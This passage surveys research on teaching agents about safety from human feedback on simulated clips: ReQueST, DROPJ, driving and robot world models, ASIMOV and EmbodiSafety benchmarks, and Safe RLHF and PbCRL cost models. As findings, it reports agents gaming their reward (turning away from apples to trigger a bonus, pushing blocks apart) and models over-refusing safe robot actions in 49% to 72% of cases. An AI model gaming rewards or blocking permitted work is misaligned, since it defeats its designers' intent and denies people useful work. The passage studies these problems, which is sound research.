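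For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained an agent with R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, giving it 1 point for each apple and taking away 1 for each fall. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. With a penalty of 5 or 10 points per fall, it didn't learn the task. ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, and its agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

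ReQueST's count of falls during training includes only accidents contractors had while making the recordings. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried hard to prevent these, and they argue that more careful explorers could bring the number close to zero. But the count leaves out any falls that happened when the researchers ran agents in the arena to choose the reward model's settings. They admit that nobody could choose settings this way where falls were real.

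In the version with blocks, the R2D2 agent hardly attempted the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the episode ended. Only ReQueST produced agents that could collect apples in this version, although they touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they had little room to get past.

### Curves and labels

When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with the three labels of the original ReQueST, their agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of success to learn from. A curve is informative whenever an apple is in view, because it rises as the agent gets closer.

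The comparison is less informative about how people should label danger. The instructions allowed no value between 0 and −10, so the curves for danger were all-or-nothing, just like the labels. The gain came from better guidance towards the apples.

The reward curves peak beside an apple, so an agent collects the most reward by walking up to one and staying there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 for eating. The program awarded it when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 (on a scale from −1 to 1) and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as happens when an apple vanishes. Some agents produced the same pattern by repeatedly approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

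More curves would not have helped much, since the agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 of them. The simulator kept improving with more recordings, but it also caused most of the agent's failures. Simulated apples flickered in and out of existence, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours.

### Learning without a single recorded fall

The contractors sometimes made mistakes, so the simulator had learned from a few real falls. To check whether these mattered, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall or a touched block and retrained the simulator. They then collected new curves on the new simulator's clips and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as the earlier ones in both versions of the arena.

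This is the most important result in the study, and the instructions for drawing curves probably explain it. The contractor marked the approach to the edge as bad, and the explorers had recorded plenty of close views of the edge without falling, so the reward model could learn what the edge looks like from nearby. Suppose a 100-step plan takes the agent across 10 steps of floor near the edge and then over it. Each of those 10 frames scores −1. The simulator has no recording of what comes next, so it may generate a blur, which scores about 0. The plan's total is −10, which is lower than the 0 for a plan in which the agent faces a wall for 100 steps, so the agent stays on the platform although the simulator has never shown a fall.

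The control therefore shows that ReQueST can work with a simulator trained without recordings of the disaster. The near-unsafe states were enough, so the simulator didn't have to depict the disaster, and the control doesn't show that such a simulator could.

A simulator trained without any recordings of falls might show the floor continuing past the edge instead of a blur. If it also showed an apple there, the protection would fail, because the bonus of 100 would easily outweigh the 10 points lost on the way. No apple lay beyond the edge in these arenas, so the agents had little reason to take that risk. But the delivery robot does have a reason to use the stairs, since they are a shortcut.

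The recordings also have to include the approach to the danger. These explorers were instructed to visit the edges. For the delivery robot, someone would have to drive it to the top of the staircase and stop, repeatedly and from different angles. Thousands of ordinary deliveries that never pass the stairs would not be a substitute. With a gripped porcelain cup, there is no visible boundary to record.

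The control is also limited because the contractors slipped in only a small share of the 15,000 recordings, so even the first simulator had few falls to learn from. The experiment therefore compares a simulator that learned from few falls with one that learned from none. We still don't know how much safer an agent would be if its simulator could generate many realistic falls.

### Near misses that always end well

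In the arena, the simulator's predictions beyond the edge didn't matter, because the penalty came earlier. Other systems score the predicted outcome itself. A car's planner, for example, may simulate several routes and reject those that end in a crash. For such a system, safe recordings can be misleading as well as incomplete.

Driving datasets contain dangerous moments, but the driver nearly always gets out of them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two driving simulators, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage from just before real collisions. The simulators often generated a future without a collision. In their training data, cars on a collision course had almost always missed each other.

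Viewers can tell that something is wrong when a simulated video blurs, but not when it smoothly shows a narrow escape where a real car would have crashed. If ReQueST showed a person such a video, they might label it safe, which would be correct for the video but wrong for the real road. A reward model could not infer the crash from that label, even if many people agreed on it.

Simulators trained on good drivers can also fail to simulate bad driving. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) commanded Vista to steer off the road, and the generated video did not follow the command. This is a problem for any method that searches for dangerous actions, because the search could pick the action a person ought to judge and the simulator would return a video of something milder.

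### Other people's disasters

Both groups responded by adding the missing danger to the training data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* trained its simulator on 6,194 crash clips from a collection of accident videos, together with ordinary driving. It also gave extra weight in training to the parts of the picture showing other road users, since a pedestrian about to be hit may fill only a few pixels. The new simulator predicted collisions more faithfully.

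A model trained this way might learn that dashcam footage ends in a crash, so the researchers tested it on uneventful clips from the same accident collection and on ordinary driving. Its rate of false collisions stayed fairly low. They then chose 200 scenes in which two driving programs proposed different routes and only one route succeeded. The new simulator picked the better route more reliably than Vista did.

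Yang and colleagues collected examples of bad driving in CARLA, a driving simulator that runs on programmed physics. They let a simulated car choose its steering and speed at random, which harms nobody. They then trained a model on 88,000 CARLA clips, some of careful driving and some of random driving, along with about 4 million clips of real driving. The model could generate realistic video of a car leaving a real road. The CARLA clips also helped it follow ordinary routes, reducing its average error on careful human driving from 1.18 to 0.86.

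*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to robot arms, training the robot by trial and error entirely inside a video world model. For each group of four tasks, the researchers collected 1,500 runs in a physics simulator, half of them with a collision. The real-robot data consisted of only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. In simulated tests with obstacles near the target, the robot finished 53% of its tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for the best competing method. With obstacles in new places along its path, the two rates were almost equal (49.6% and 49.5%). On five real tasks, it safely finished 70% on average, the best result of the methods tested, though there were few trials.

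A robot can learn to avoid collisions without any recording of a real one. However, collisions with obstacles are among the easier accidents to program, and the simulated labels recorded only whether there was contact, not how hard it was.

A third source is video that people have already filmed. In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. The simulator can generate scenes that Waymo's cars had never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. It also produces matching data for lidar, the laser sensor that the cars use to measure distance.

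The delivery robot's operator may have no recordings of a fall down the stairs, but the internet has many. The coverage of a simulator trained on internet video depends on what people have filmed, which is far more than one careful robot could record. Coverage will still be thin for accidents that are rarely filmed or look unremarkable on video, such as a chemical leak or a deleted database.

It is harder to establish whether the generated disasters are accurate. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with its announcement. A convincing picture of a flood may still be wrong about how deep the water is or when a car will stall in it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Towards Safe World Models*, that realistic images can hide physical errors.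 Simulating a hazard also doesn't guarantee that a car will cope with it. In November 2026 Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area after cars stalled on flooded streets, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. There is no evidence that the simulator was at fault.

### Steering a simulator towards failure

Even a simulator that can generate an accident may rarely do so. If a robot's action leads to a spill in 2% of the futures the simulator generates, ten random samples will include a spill only 18% of the time. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for the failure directly.

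Many video simulators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video appears. If the opening picture and the robot's actions are fixed, the starting noise alone determines which future the model generates. The method therefore adjusts the noise, a little at a time, to raise the total of

log p(yes) − log p(no) + plausibility

The probabilities come from a second model that can interpret video and judge, for example, whether coffee beans spill. The plausibility term goes down when the noise stops looking like an ordinary random draw. In a test with a simple simulated car, where the researchers knew exactly which failures were possible, leaving this term out produced many impossible failures. The plausibility term serves much the same purpose as the realism term in ReQueST's search.

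Seo and colleagues tried the method on 100 recorded robot runs that had ended in failure. Random sampling found the failure in 54% of them, and steering in 94%. They also used steering to improve a robot's policy. They gave a successful demonstration a tenth of the usual weight in training if the steered simulator predicted that it could easily have failed. The robot's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

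In another experiment, they steered two versions of Vista towards collisions, only one of which had trained on collision videos. The version without that training could not generate a collision even with steering, and its videos matched the request less well than unsteered videos from the other version. So a better search could not make up for the missing collision training.

In other cases this restraint is useful. The method correctly produced no spill from a closed bag of coffee or an open bag of sticky sweets. But a failed search looks the same whether an accident is impossible or merely absent from the recordings. When the search finds no way for the delivery robot to fall, the operator learns something about the building only if the simulator models stairs. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that "plausible" here means only what the simulator supports.

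### Simulators that agree on the wrong answer

Sim-OPRL relies on disagreement among its predictors to detect when its simulator is unreliable. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) presents a case in which this fails. A simulated car drives among obstacles, and in one zone slippery ground makes the car move 1.5 times as fast as usual. The world model had learned from 1,500 drives without the slippery zone.

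The predictors disagreed no more when the car was inside the zone than when it was outside, and a safety filter that relied on their disagreement let the car hit an obstacle. A second filter checked whether its estimates of safety were consistent from one step to the next. It also failed, because estimates from a wrong simulator can be perfectly consistent with that simulator.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. Let ẑ be the state that the simulator predicts, and let V be the same kind of safety value as in the Skittles experiment, negative once failure is unavoidable. Their filter uses

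V̄ = the lowest V(z) among all states z within distance q of ẑ

and q grows when recent predictions have been wrong. If the simulator has been accurate, the filter hardly interferes. After a run of errors it assumes the worst over a wide range of possibilities. In the slippery zone, the error jumped as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered it away in time.

The researchers also tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the robot's camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best rival filter.

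This protection works only if a visible error occurs before the disaster. The slippery zone produced one because the car was moving too fast for a while before it reached the obstacle. But a robot in a flat corridor may predict every frame correctly until its front wheels are over the top step of a staircase. Cao and Bansal call the method reactive and say it gives no formal guarantee of safety.

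### Testing an agent and asking a person

People can use generated videos to teach an agent or to find out how an existing agent will behave. The simulator has to meet different requirements for each use.

A clip that a person will judge must be clear, but it doesn't have to predict correctly what would happen. If it shows the delivery robot falling after a turn that would have been harmless in reality, "unsafe" is still the right label for the fall, and the reward model can learn from it. When the simulator is used to test the robot, the same clip is a false alarm. The opposite error is worse, because a clip that shows a safe descent when the real robot would fall could lead a company to release a dangerous machine. A test must also stay coherent for the whole task, whereas a clip for judgement can be very short.

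Rahtz and colleagues' simulators were good enough for clips of 50 frames, but too unreliable over a full episode to test the finished agent in. The researchers could therefore only inspect the agent's parts. They used a keyboard to move around the simulator while a graph showed the predicted reward, and tried actions such as backing off the edge. The agent still relied on the simulator's forecasts to plan, so correct human labels alone could not have made it safe.

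Newer simulators can support some testing. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted Google's video generator Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will see as it moves. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the robot's policy. On familiar tasks, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

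To test safety, the researchers used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of the workspace, then let the simulated robot act. It moved its gripper into a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors. The researchers then recreated these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

That check is good evidence that the simulator's warnings can be right, but it doesn't show whether the simulator missed other dangers, because the researchers reproduced only scenes in which it had already found a problem. To estimate how often it misses one, they would have to run the real robot in scenes where the simulator predicted no danger, and some of those runs might do harm. Props can reduce the risk for scissors and hands, but not for every hazard.

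These scenes were also fairly easy to simulate. The simulator only had to predict that a gripper would reach a hand, because people could tell why that was bad without seeing an injury, as in the apple arena. It still has trouble simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and in one video a new object spontaneously appeared while the gripper was handling another. Each test lasted only eight seconds. Google also filters unsafe content out of Veo's general training data. If that filter catches footage of accidents, it removes some of the data that would help the simulator predict them.

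People scored the generated videos by hand, much as they do in ReQueST, but Choromanski and colleagues used the scores to evaluate the robot's policies, not to train a reward model. Using this video generator in ReQueST would give it a much better simulator than it had in 2022, but would also create a new risk if the developers tested the agent in the same simulator. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulated test is worth more when the simulator is independent of the system under test. If the simulator shows the staircase as flat floor, a robot that used it to plan a route over the staircase will also pass a test in it.

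## How well people judge dangers they only see on a screen

Even with an accurate simulator, a reward model learns correctly only if the person watching judges correctly. That person may overlook the danger, misread a clip that doesn't look real, or care less about a simulated accident because nobody is really hurt. How much these errors affect the reward model depends partly on the form of the person's answer.

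### Four forms of answer

A person can put each moment of a clip into a category, such as ReQueST's good, neutral and unsafe. The "unsafe" label is absolute, but it doesn't distinguish a scratched wall from a death. A drawn curve, like those in the apple arena, also shows how close the agent is to its goal. Comparing two clips is easier when the person can't put a number on what they see, such as how smooth a drive is. But comparisons are only relative. If the delivery robot falls down the stairs in one clip and runs into a child in the other, the person will pick the fall, and the reward model learns only that falling is better than hitting a child.

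The fourth form, a comparison with a reason, is the basis of DROPJ, a method by Kazantzidis and colleagues. DROPJ trains a simulator on recordings, as ReQueST does, but gets its clips from a person's driving instead of a search. The person drives inside the simulator with the keyboard for a few minutes, exploring freely and deliberately going where a real car should not. The system cuts these drives into short clips and shows them in random pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which one they prefer. They can skip any pair they can't make out.

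The answers become values of μ, the label in the Bradley-Terry loss:

| First clip | Second clip | Preference | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | not asked | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | not asked | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | first | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | second | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | neither | 0.5 |

The loss for a pair is smallest when the predicted probability equals μ. For an ordinary preference, with μ at 0.75, this happens when the returns differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. When μ is 1, the loss keeps shrinking as the difference grows. Training therefore pushes the returns of safe and unsafe clips further apart than those of fast and slow ones.

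Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a proof that the reward model will put safety first. They argue that when the network is undecided, a safety label affects it twice as strongly as an ordinary one (0.5 against 0.25). That is a good reason to expect safer behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network will rank every dangerous clip below every safe one.

The method also discards some of the person's judgment. Two crashes get the same label as two equally good drives, so the network learns from that pair that the crashes are equal, but not that they are bad. It can learn that crashes are bad only from pairs that compare a crash with a safe clip.

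### Crashing on purpose

Kazantzidis and colleagues first tested DROPJ on Car Racing, the game that Reddy and colleagues had used for ReQueST. They needed real people to do the labelling because the game's own scoring function doesn't apply to pictures made by a simulator. The main results are based on one person's answers, and a second person later repeated part of the labelling.

The researchers recorded 600 drives to train the simulator. Most were safe, but some included deliberate mistakes to stand in for past failures or controlled accidents. They count no unsafe states during training because the agent never practised in the real game, but this count excludes the mistakes in the recordings. For real catastrophes, they suggest recording states close to the danger, such as a car near a cliff, and marking them as unsafe.

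They compared DROPJ with ReQueST and with simpler versions of their own method:

| Who made the clips | Form of answer | Seconds per answer | Answers for the best agent | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (ReQueST) | Category for each step | 1.7 | 3,675 | 102 minutes |
| Person driving | Category for each step | 1.7 | 2,205 | 61 minutes |
| Person driving | Comparison, no ties | 7.1 | 500 | 59 minutes |
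| Person driving | Comparison, ties allowed | 7.4 | 500 | 62 minutes |
| Person driving | Comparison with a reason (DROPJ) | 7.9 | 500 | 66 minutes |

The table doesn't include the biggest time saving, which came from not having to wait for clips. ReQueST's search took more than three minutes to produce each 50-step clip, so the person waited about four hours for 75 clips. Driving in the simulator took five minutes. The driver's clips were also more varied, and agents trained on them scored somewhat higher, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.06).

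The search did reach a few kinds of situation that the driver missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these were probably rare ones that the agent need not prioritise. That is reasonable for a racing game, but a catastrophe may happen in a rare situation, and nobody can deliberately drive into a danger they don't know about. The researchers suggest adding a round or two of search after the driving, which would help find situations the driver missed.

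After twenty minutes of answering, all the comparison methods produced much better drivers than the category labels did. Plain comparisons did not clearly make the car safer, but adding reasons to them did. With 300 or more answers, the DROPJ car spent much less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons. It slowed down for bends, where the others often ran wide or spun. But it also scored lower, significantly so against the version that allowed ties. Kazantzidis and colleagues would choose plain comparisons for a real race and DROPJ for a city centre.

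These differences come from ten test drives with the best agent of each kind, so they can't tell us much about how results would vary between labellers. The agents had also learned something narrower than the labeller intended. They coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but drove much worse when both changed. The reward model had probably learned to reward staying on grey and avoiding green.

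### Weighing one danger against another

The second game added potholes and other cars. The person names the most serious danger in each pair, and the label uses the weight for that kind of danger instead of 1. In a version with potholes but no other cars, the researchers set the weight to 1 for grass and potholes and 0.75 for ordinary preferences. The car then avoided both dangers better than when every weight was 1. It also scored higher, because it got stuck in potholes less often.

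Lowering the pothole weight to 0.95 produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the grass weight instead produced a car that swerved onto the grass to stay well clear of potholes. These small changes matter because a weight of 1 requires an unlimited gap in return between safe and unsafe, while 0.95 requires a gap of only ln 19, or about 2.9.

With other cars on the road, the dangers affected each other. When the researchers lowered the weight on collisions to 0.98, the car also hit more potholes, because collisions knocked it into them. Giving ordinary preferences less weight no longer reduced every kind of accident. Collisions fell, but the other two kinds rose. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that the labeller had marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle but hadn't yet hit it. Those clips counted as safe, so the low marks were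 recorded as ordinary preferences and given less weight with the rest. Letting the labeller mark near-unsafe states as a safety matter would avoid this.

Somebody still has to choose the weights, which express how bad each harm is compared with the others, because the person watching the clips doesn't decide that. Kazantzidis and colleagues hope that common tasks will come to have standard values that operators could then adjust.

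### When two people judge the same clips

The second labeller answered the same 600 DROPJ questions about the first game. At least one clip was unsafe in 325 of them. The two labellers disagreed on six of these, which Kazantzidis and colleagues report as about 2%, after leaving out the 32 that only one labeller answered. They disagreed on 23% of the 103 pairs in which both clips were safe, mostly about awkward driving that could be judged either way.

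The 2% applies only to clips that both people thought they could judge. At least one of them skipped 210 of the 600 questions (35%), and both skipped 172 of those. Some pairs were ambiguous, and in others the simulator had produced an impossible picture. Labellers are right to skip impossible pictures, because a confident guess would teach the reward model something false. But if a simulator is least reliable in dangerous situations, labellers will skip those most, and the reward model will learn least about them.

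A small difference in how two people judged clips near the edge of the road also affected how the agent drove. The second labeller mostly treated borderline clips as safe, while the first had marked them unsafe or skipped them. The agent trained on the second person's labels still never touched the grass in its tests, but it drove near the edge more often.

To test how well the method tolerates mistakes, the researchers changed answers at random. With 60% of the answers about safe pairs changed, DROPJ's car still stayed off the grass almost completely, while plain comparisons did much worse. Errors about unsafe clips did far more damage. DROPJ tolerated some of these errors at rates up to about 10%, but it had failed by 15%. Labellers therefore need to concentrate on judging safety and can be careless about style.

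To catch mistakes, Kazantzidis and colleagues also trained several reward models on answers known to be correct, then asked the person to look again whenever a new answer differed too much from the models' prediction. In a preliminary test, this easily caught plain oversights. It would not catch a danger the person had misunderstood from the start, because the models would have learned the same misunderstanding.

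### Judging generated hazards

The racing games have at most three kinds of danger, and the labeller knows them all, but household robots face far more. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a test of whether AI models recognise these dangers. One part starts from an ordinary picture taken by a robot in a home or office. An AI model proposes a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. The AI model then writes a situation and several instructions, some acceptable and some not. For example, picking up the chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

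For another part, a language model turned short injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into scenes told by the person about to be hurt. In one, a man is slicing carrots and the proposed action is to forget the guard on the slicer. For each scene, the question is whether the proposed action is undesirable.

People supplied 1,140 labels and settled doubtful cases by voting. Each label records only the winning answer, so we can't tell from the labels alone how much people agreed. Without written rules, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human answers 83.6% of the time over the whole test and about 90% of the time on the injury scenes, where GPT-4 Turbo did equally well. A short set of safety rules raised Gemini's score on the injury scenes to 94.7%.

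These scores are weaker evidence of the ability to see danger than they seem. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that one can often tell from the text alone that an instruction in the generated picture set is bad. For example, "Ignore the child and crush the trash" sounds wrong without a picture. They added a smaller set of instructions, such as "place finger under this", that can be judged only with the picture.

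Video is a harder test. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) generated five- to ten-second clips of safe scenes that may turn dangerous. Five people watched each clip and marked, among other things, the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. An overseer who blocks actions has to make the same judgement, but in real time. The researchers kept a clip only if at least 60% of the raters agreed and the standard deviation of their chosen moments was below one second. They also removed clips that looked unreal or broke the laws of physics.

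Removing the clips that people disagreed about is sensible for a test that needs correct answers, but those clips would show how often people misjudge a generated danger. The 287 remaining clips show only how models handle dangers that people mostly agree about. The leading models of September 2025 named the likely injury correctly in 92% of written scenes. On video, accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer about when to step in on 56% of the clips.

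Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, measured how closely experts agreed on what a robot should do in hazardous situations shown on a screen. They generated videos of the situations, because staging them would have been unsafe or impractical, and took still pictures and short sequences from the videos. The possible answers were to carry on, refuse, ask a question or take precautions, and for sequences also to recover from a failure or call a person. Three experts relabelled 320 examples without seeing the existing answers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84 for single pictures and 0.81 for sequences, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The majority answer matched the existing one for 94% of the pictures and 92% of the sequences.

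Experts can usually tell what a robot should do from a generated picture, at least when reviewers have already removed the unclear examples. But high agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right about the real world, since a misleading video would mislead all three of them.

Current models fall well short of the experts. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the sixteen that Cui and colleagues tested, chose the right response about 72% of the time. On the single pictures, it let the robot carry on in fewer than 5% of the cases that called for caution, but held it back in 49% of the cases where carrying on was safe. If it replaced human labellers, it would miss few of these dangers but would often teach a robot to avoid harmless actions. Training a small model on 40,000 examples of this kind had a similar effect. On the sequences, the trained model no longer let the robot carry on when it should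 have stopped, but it interfered with 72% of the safe steps.

### When nothing real is at stake

A labeller may recognise a danger and still take it less seriously because it is imaginary. The nearest evidence comes from moral dilemmas. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes an experiment in which people chose whether five children or one child in a Ugandan orphanage would lose meals. The researchers told them that a real donation depended on their choices. More people stepped in to help the five than said they would in an imaginary trolley problem. But the two cases also had different victims and different stakes, a meal or a life, so the result doesn't show that real consequences made the difference.

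Changing the setting of an imaginary dilemma can change how people judge it. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the trolley problem into a more familiar setting. People's judgements in the standard version depend on the role of the person who has to decide, but this effect reversed in the familiar setting.

Realism also affects how much care people take. In the experiments in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, people took dilemmas from history more seriously than trolley problems and spent longer on them. A labeller watching hundreds of blurry clips of a toy car may pay less attention than one watching a real street, and so miss more dangers.

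None of these experiments asked people to label an accident. *What we say and what we do* notes that people seem more reluctant to harm someone the more directly they have to do it. Labelling a clip is simpler in one respect, because the labeller harms nobody and only has to say whether the outcome is acceptable. People seem unlikely to call a fall down the stairs safe just because the robot in the video isn't real.

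The dilemmas are more relevant when the labeller has to weigh a danger against something else. Reddy and colleagues explain hypothetical questions with a thought experiment in which a driver's answer to the trolley problem shows which moral theory the driver holds. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises reading "do something" as a sign of one moral theory and "do nothing" as a sign of another. A driver who leaves the train on its track may simply dislike interfering. A reward model that learned a principle from that answer could apply it in cases where the driver would not.

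People comparing clips may also accept more risk for speed than they would in real life. In a game, a person may prefer a fast drive along the edge of a cliff to a slow one further away because it looks skilful. With a real passenger in the car, the same person might choose the slow drive. A second labeller would not reveal this error if both treated the clips as a game. DROPJ limits the problem by having labellers judge safety first, so a fast drive that ends in a crash can never beat a slow, safe one. But if a labeller calls the cliff-edge drive safe because the car stayed on the road, speed can still decide the comparison.

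## Scoring safety separately from task success, in robots and language models

DROPJ asks people about safety first, but then combines their answers about safety and speed into one reward. Any single score fixes how much ordinary success can offset a disaster. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, a disaster loses 1,000 and staying at the depot earns nothing. If p is the chance of disaster, a delivery is worth 10 − 1,000p points on average, so a robot that maximises this score will accept any delivery with a risk below 1%. If the company raises the reward for urgent deliveries to 100 points, the robot will accept risks of up to 10% on them, even though a disaster is as bad as before.

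As with the penalty for falling down the stairs, comparing clips can hardly show whether the penalty for a disaster should be 1,000 or 100, yet at 100 the robot would accept risks ten times as high. People could reveal the right penalty by choosing between gambles, such as a cancelled delivery and a delivery with a 1% risk of disaster, but a clip shows only one outcome, not how likely it was.

Adding a learned reward to a separate task reward brings the same difficulty back. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider a crowd whose members have different goals but all want to avoid the same dangers. They prove that if this shared aversion is strong enough, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. But when they added the learned reward to the reward for a new task, the results depended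 heavily on how they weighted the two. The learned reward also reflected the majority's goals. In one test, most of the data favoured a simulated robot that stood still over one that ran, and the reward model overrated standing still. Lin and Brown's own method instead uses the preferences to learn a set of skills that should all be safe, and uses the new task's reward only to decide how to combine them.

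### A reward, a cost and a limit

Another approach is to train a reward model for the task and a cost model for harm alone. The agent then has to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

If a disaster has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, the expected cost of a delivery is its chance of disaster. Setting the limit d to 0.0001 allows an average of one disaster per 10,000 deliveries, however large the reward for a delivery. The designer chooses an acceptable risk instead of a penalty. This is still a soft constraint, and if no label covers the staircase, the cost model lacks training data about it, just as a reward model would.

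*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) brought this approach to language models. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human preferences.) Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

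The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train the cost model through the Bradley-Terry formula, with the more harmful answer getting the higher cost. Since that formula depends only on differences, it cannot show where harm begins. The safe and unsafe labels supply this zero point. For each answer with cost C, the loss includes

ln(1 + exp(−s × C))

where s is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. A harmful answer adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, but 2.13 if its cost is −2. Training therefore pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

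Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to cost no more than zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the language model to raise

average reward − λ × average cost

The second adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily harm is penalized. λ rises when the average harm score is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the average is under it. Training keeps adjusting λ until the model meets the limit, so nobody has to guess the right value in advance.

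A limit on the average harm score can still allow a very harmful answer. Suppose nine harmless answers score −2 each and one very harmful answer scores 10. The average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. The harmless answers can offset the harmful one because their scores are negative. If a disaster scored 1 and everything else 0, good behaviour could not offset it. Dai and colleagues let the user tighten the limit, which makes such answers less likely but does not rule them out.

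Three rounds of Safe RLHF training on Alpaca-7B, a small language model, reduced the share of harmful answers in the researchers' evaluation from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The researchers then replaced λ, the weight that Safe RLHF adjusts during training to balance safety and helpfulness, with seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate values improved both less than Safe RLHF did. Crowdworkers also agreed more often when they judged the two goals separately. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness rankings and 67% of safety rankings, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

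Separate scoring was only part of the reason harmful answers became less common. From the second round on, researchers also searched for questions that drew harmful answers and added those questions to the training data. They could do this safely because a harmful answer in a laboratory is only text.

### When the ranking is right and the average is wrong

A cost model can rank every outcome correctly and still badly underestimate the average harm. Suppose 95 out of 100 drives cause no harm and the other five cause 1,000 units each. The average is 50, well over a limit of 20. A cost model that scores those five drives at 100 each and the rest at 0 ranks them all correctly, but its average is 5, so the driver appears safe.

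*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that Bradley-Terry cost models tend to make this error. Real harm often has a heavy tail, meaning a few cases are far worse than the rest. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit others soon afterwards. The learned costs spread more evenly around the threshold and miss the tail.

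PbCRL adds a "dead zone" to the loss. For an unsafe trajectory, the loss uses C − δ in place of C, so training pushes the cost above a positive number δ instead of just above zero. The method first trains the cost model on stored comparisons and safety labels. Then, while the agent learns, people label small batches of its new behaviour, and the method adjusts δ until the model predicts unsafe trajectories about as often as people report them.

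Li and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot tasks. The table gives the average true cost in the three navigation tasks, where the robot has to avoid obstacles. The third column is for an agent that received the true costs during training.

| Task | Limit | True costs | Bradley-Terry costs | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Pushing an object | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
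| Pressing a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

PbCRL kept the average within the limit in all six tasks, while the Bradley-Terry version exceeded it in five. The extra safety reduced performance somewhat. In the pushing task, for instance, the return was 3.2 instead of 4.1. In two simulated motorway tasks with a limit of 0.1, PbCRL's costs were 0.07 and 0.08, and the Bradley-Terry version again exceeded the limit. In a preliminary test on a small language model, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, PbCRL's win rate for harmlessness was 82%, compared with 77% for Safe RLHF.

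The results support the objection to Bradley-Terry costs, but the dead zone does not measure how bad a disaster is. It uses the same δ for a scratch and a death, and the adjustment during training matches the frequency of harm, not its severity. In the tests, a δ of 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small to help much and 2 made the robot overcautious. Li and colleagues could compare these values because the simulator gave them the true costs. They also assume that people's answers contain no errors.

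Separate models create another problem in long tasks. A chatbot's answer can count as a single decision, but a robot makes many decisions in a row, and small errors in the learned reward and cost add up. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore train the policy directly. Their method, PRESA, uses recorded segments of behaviour, with comparisons for task performance and a safe or unsafe label for each segment. It scores a segment by

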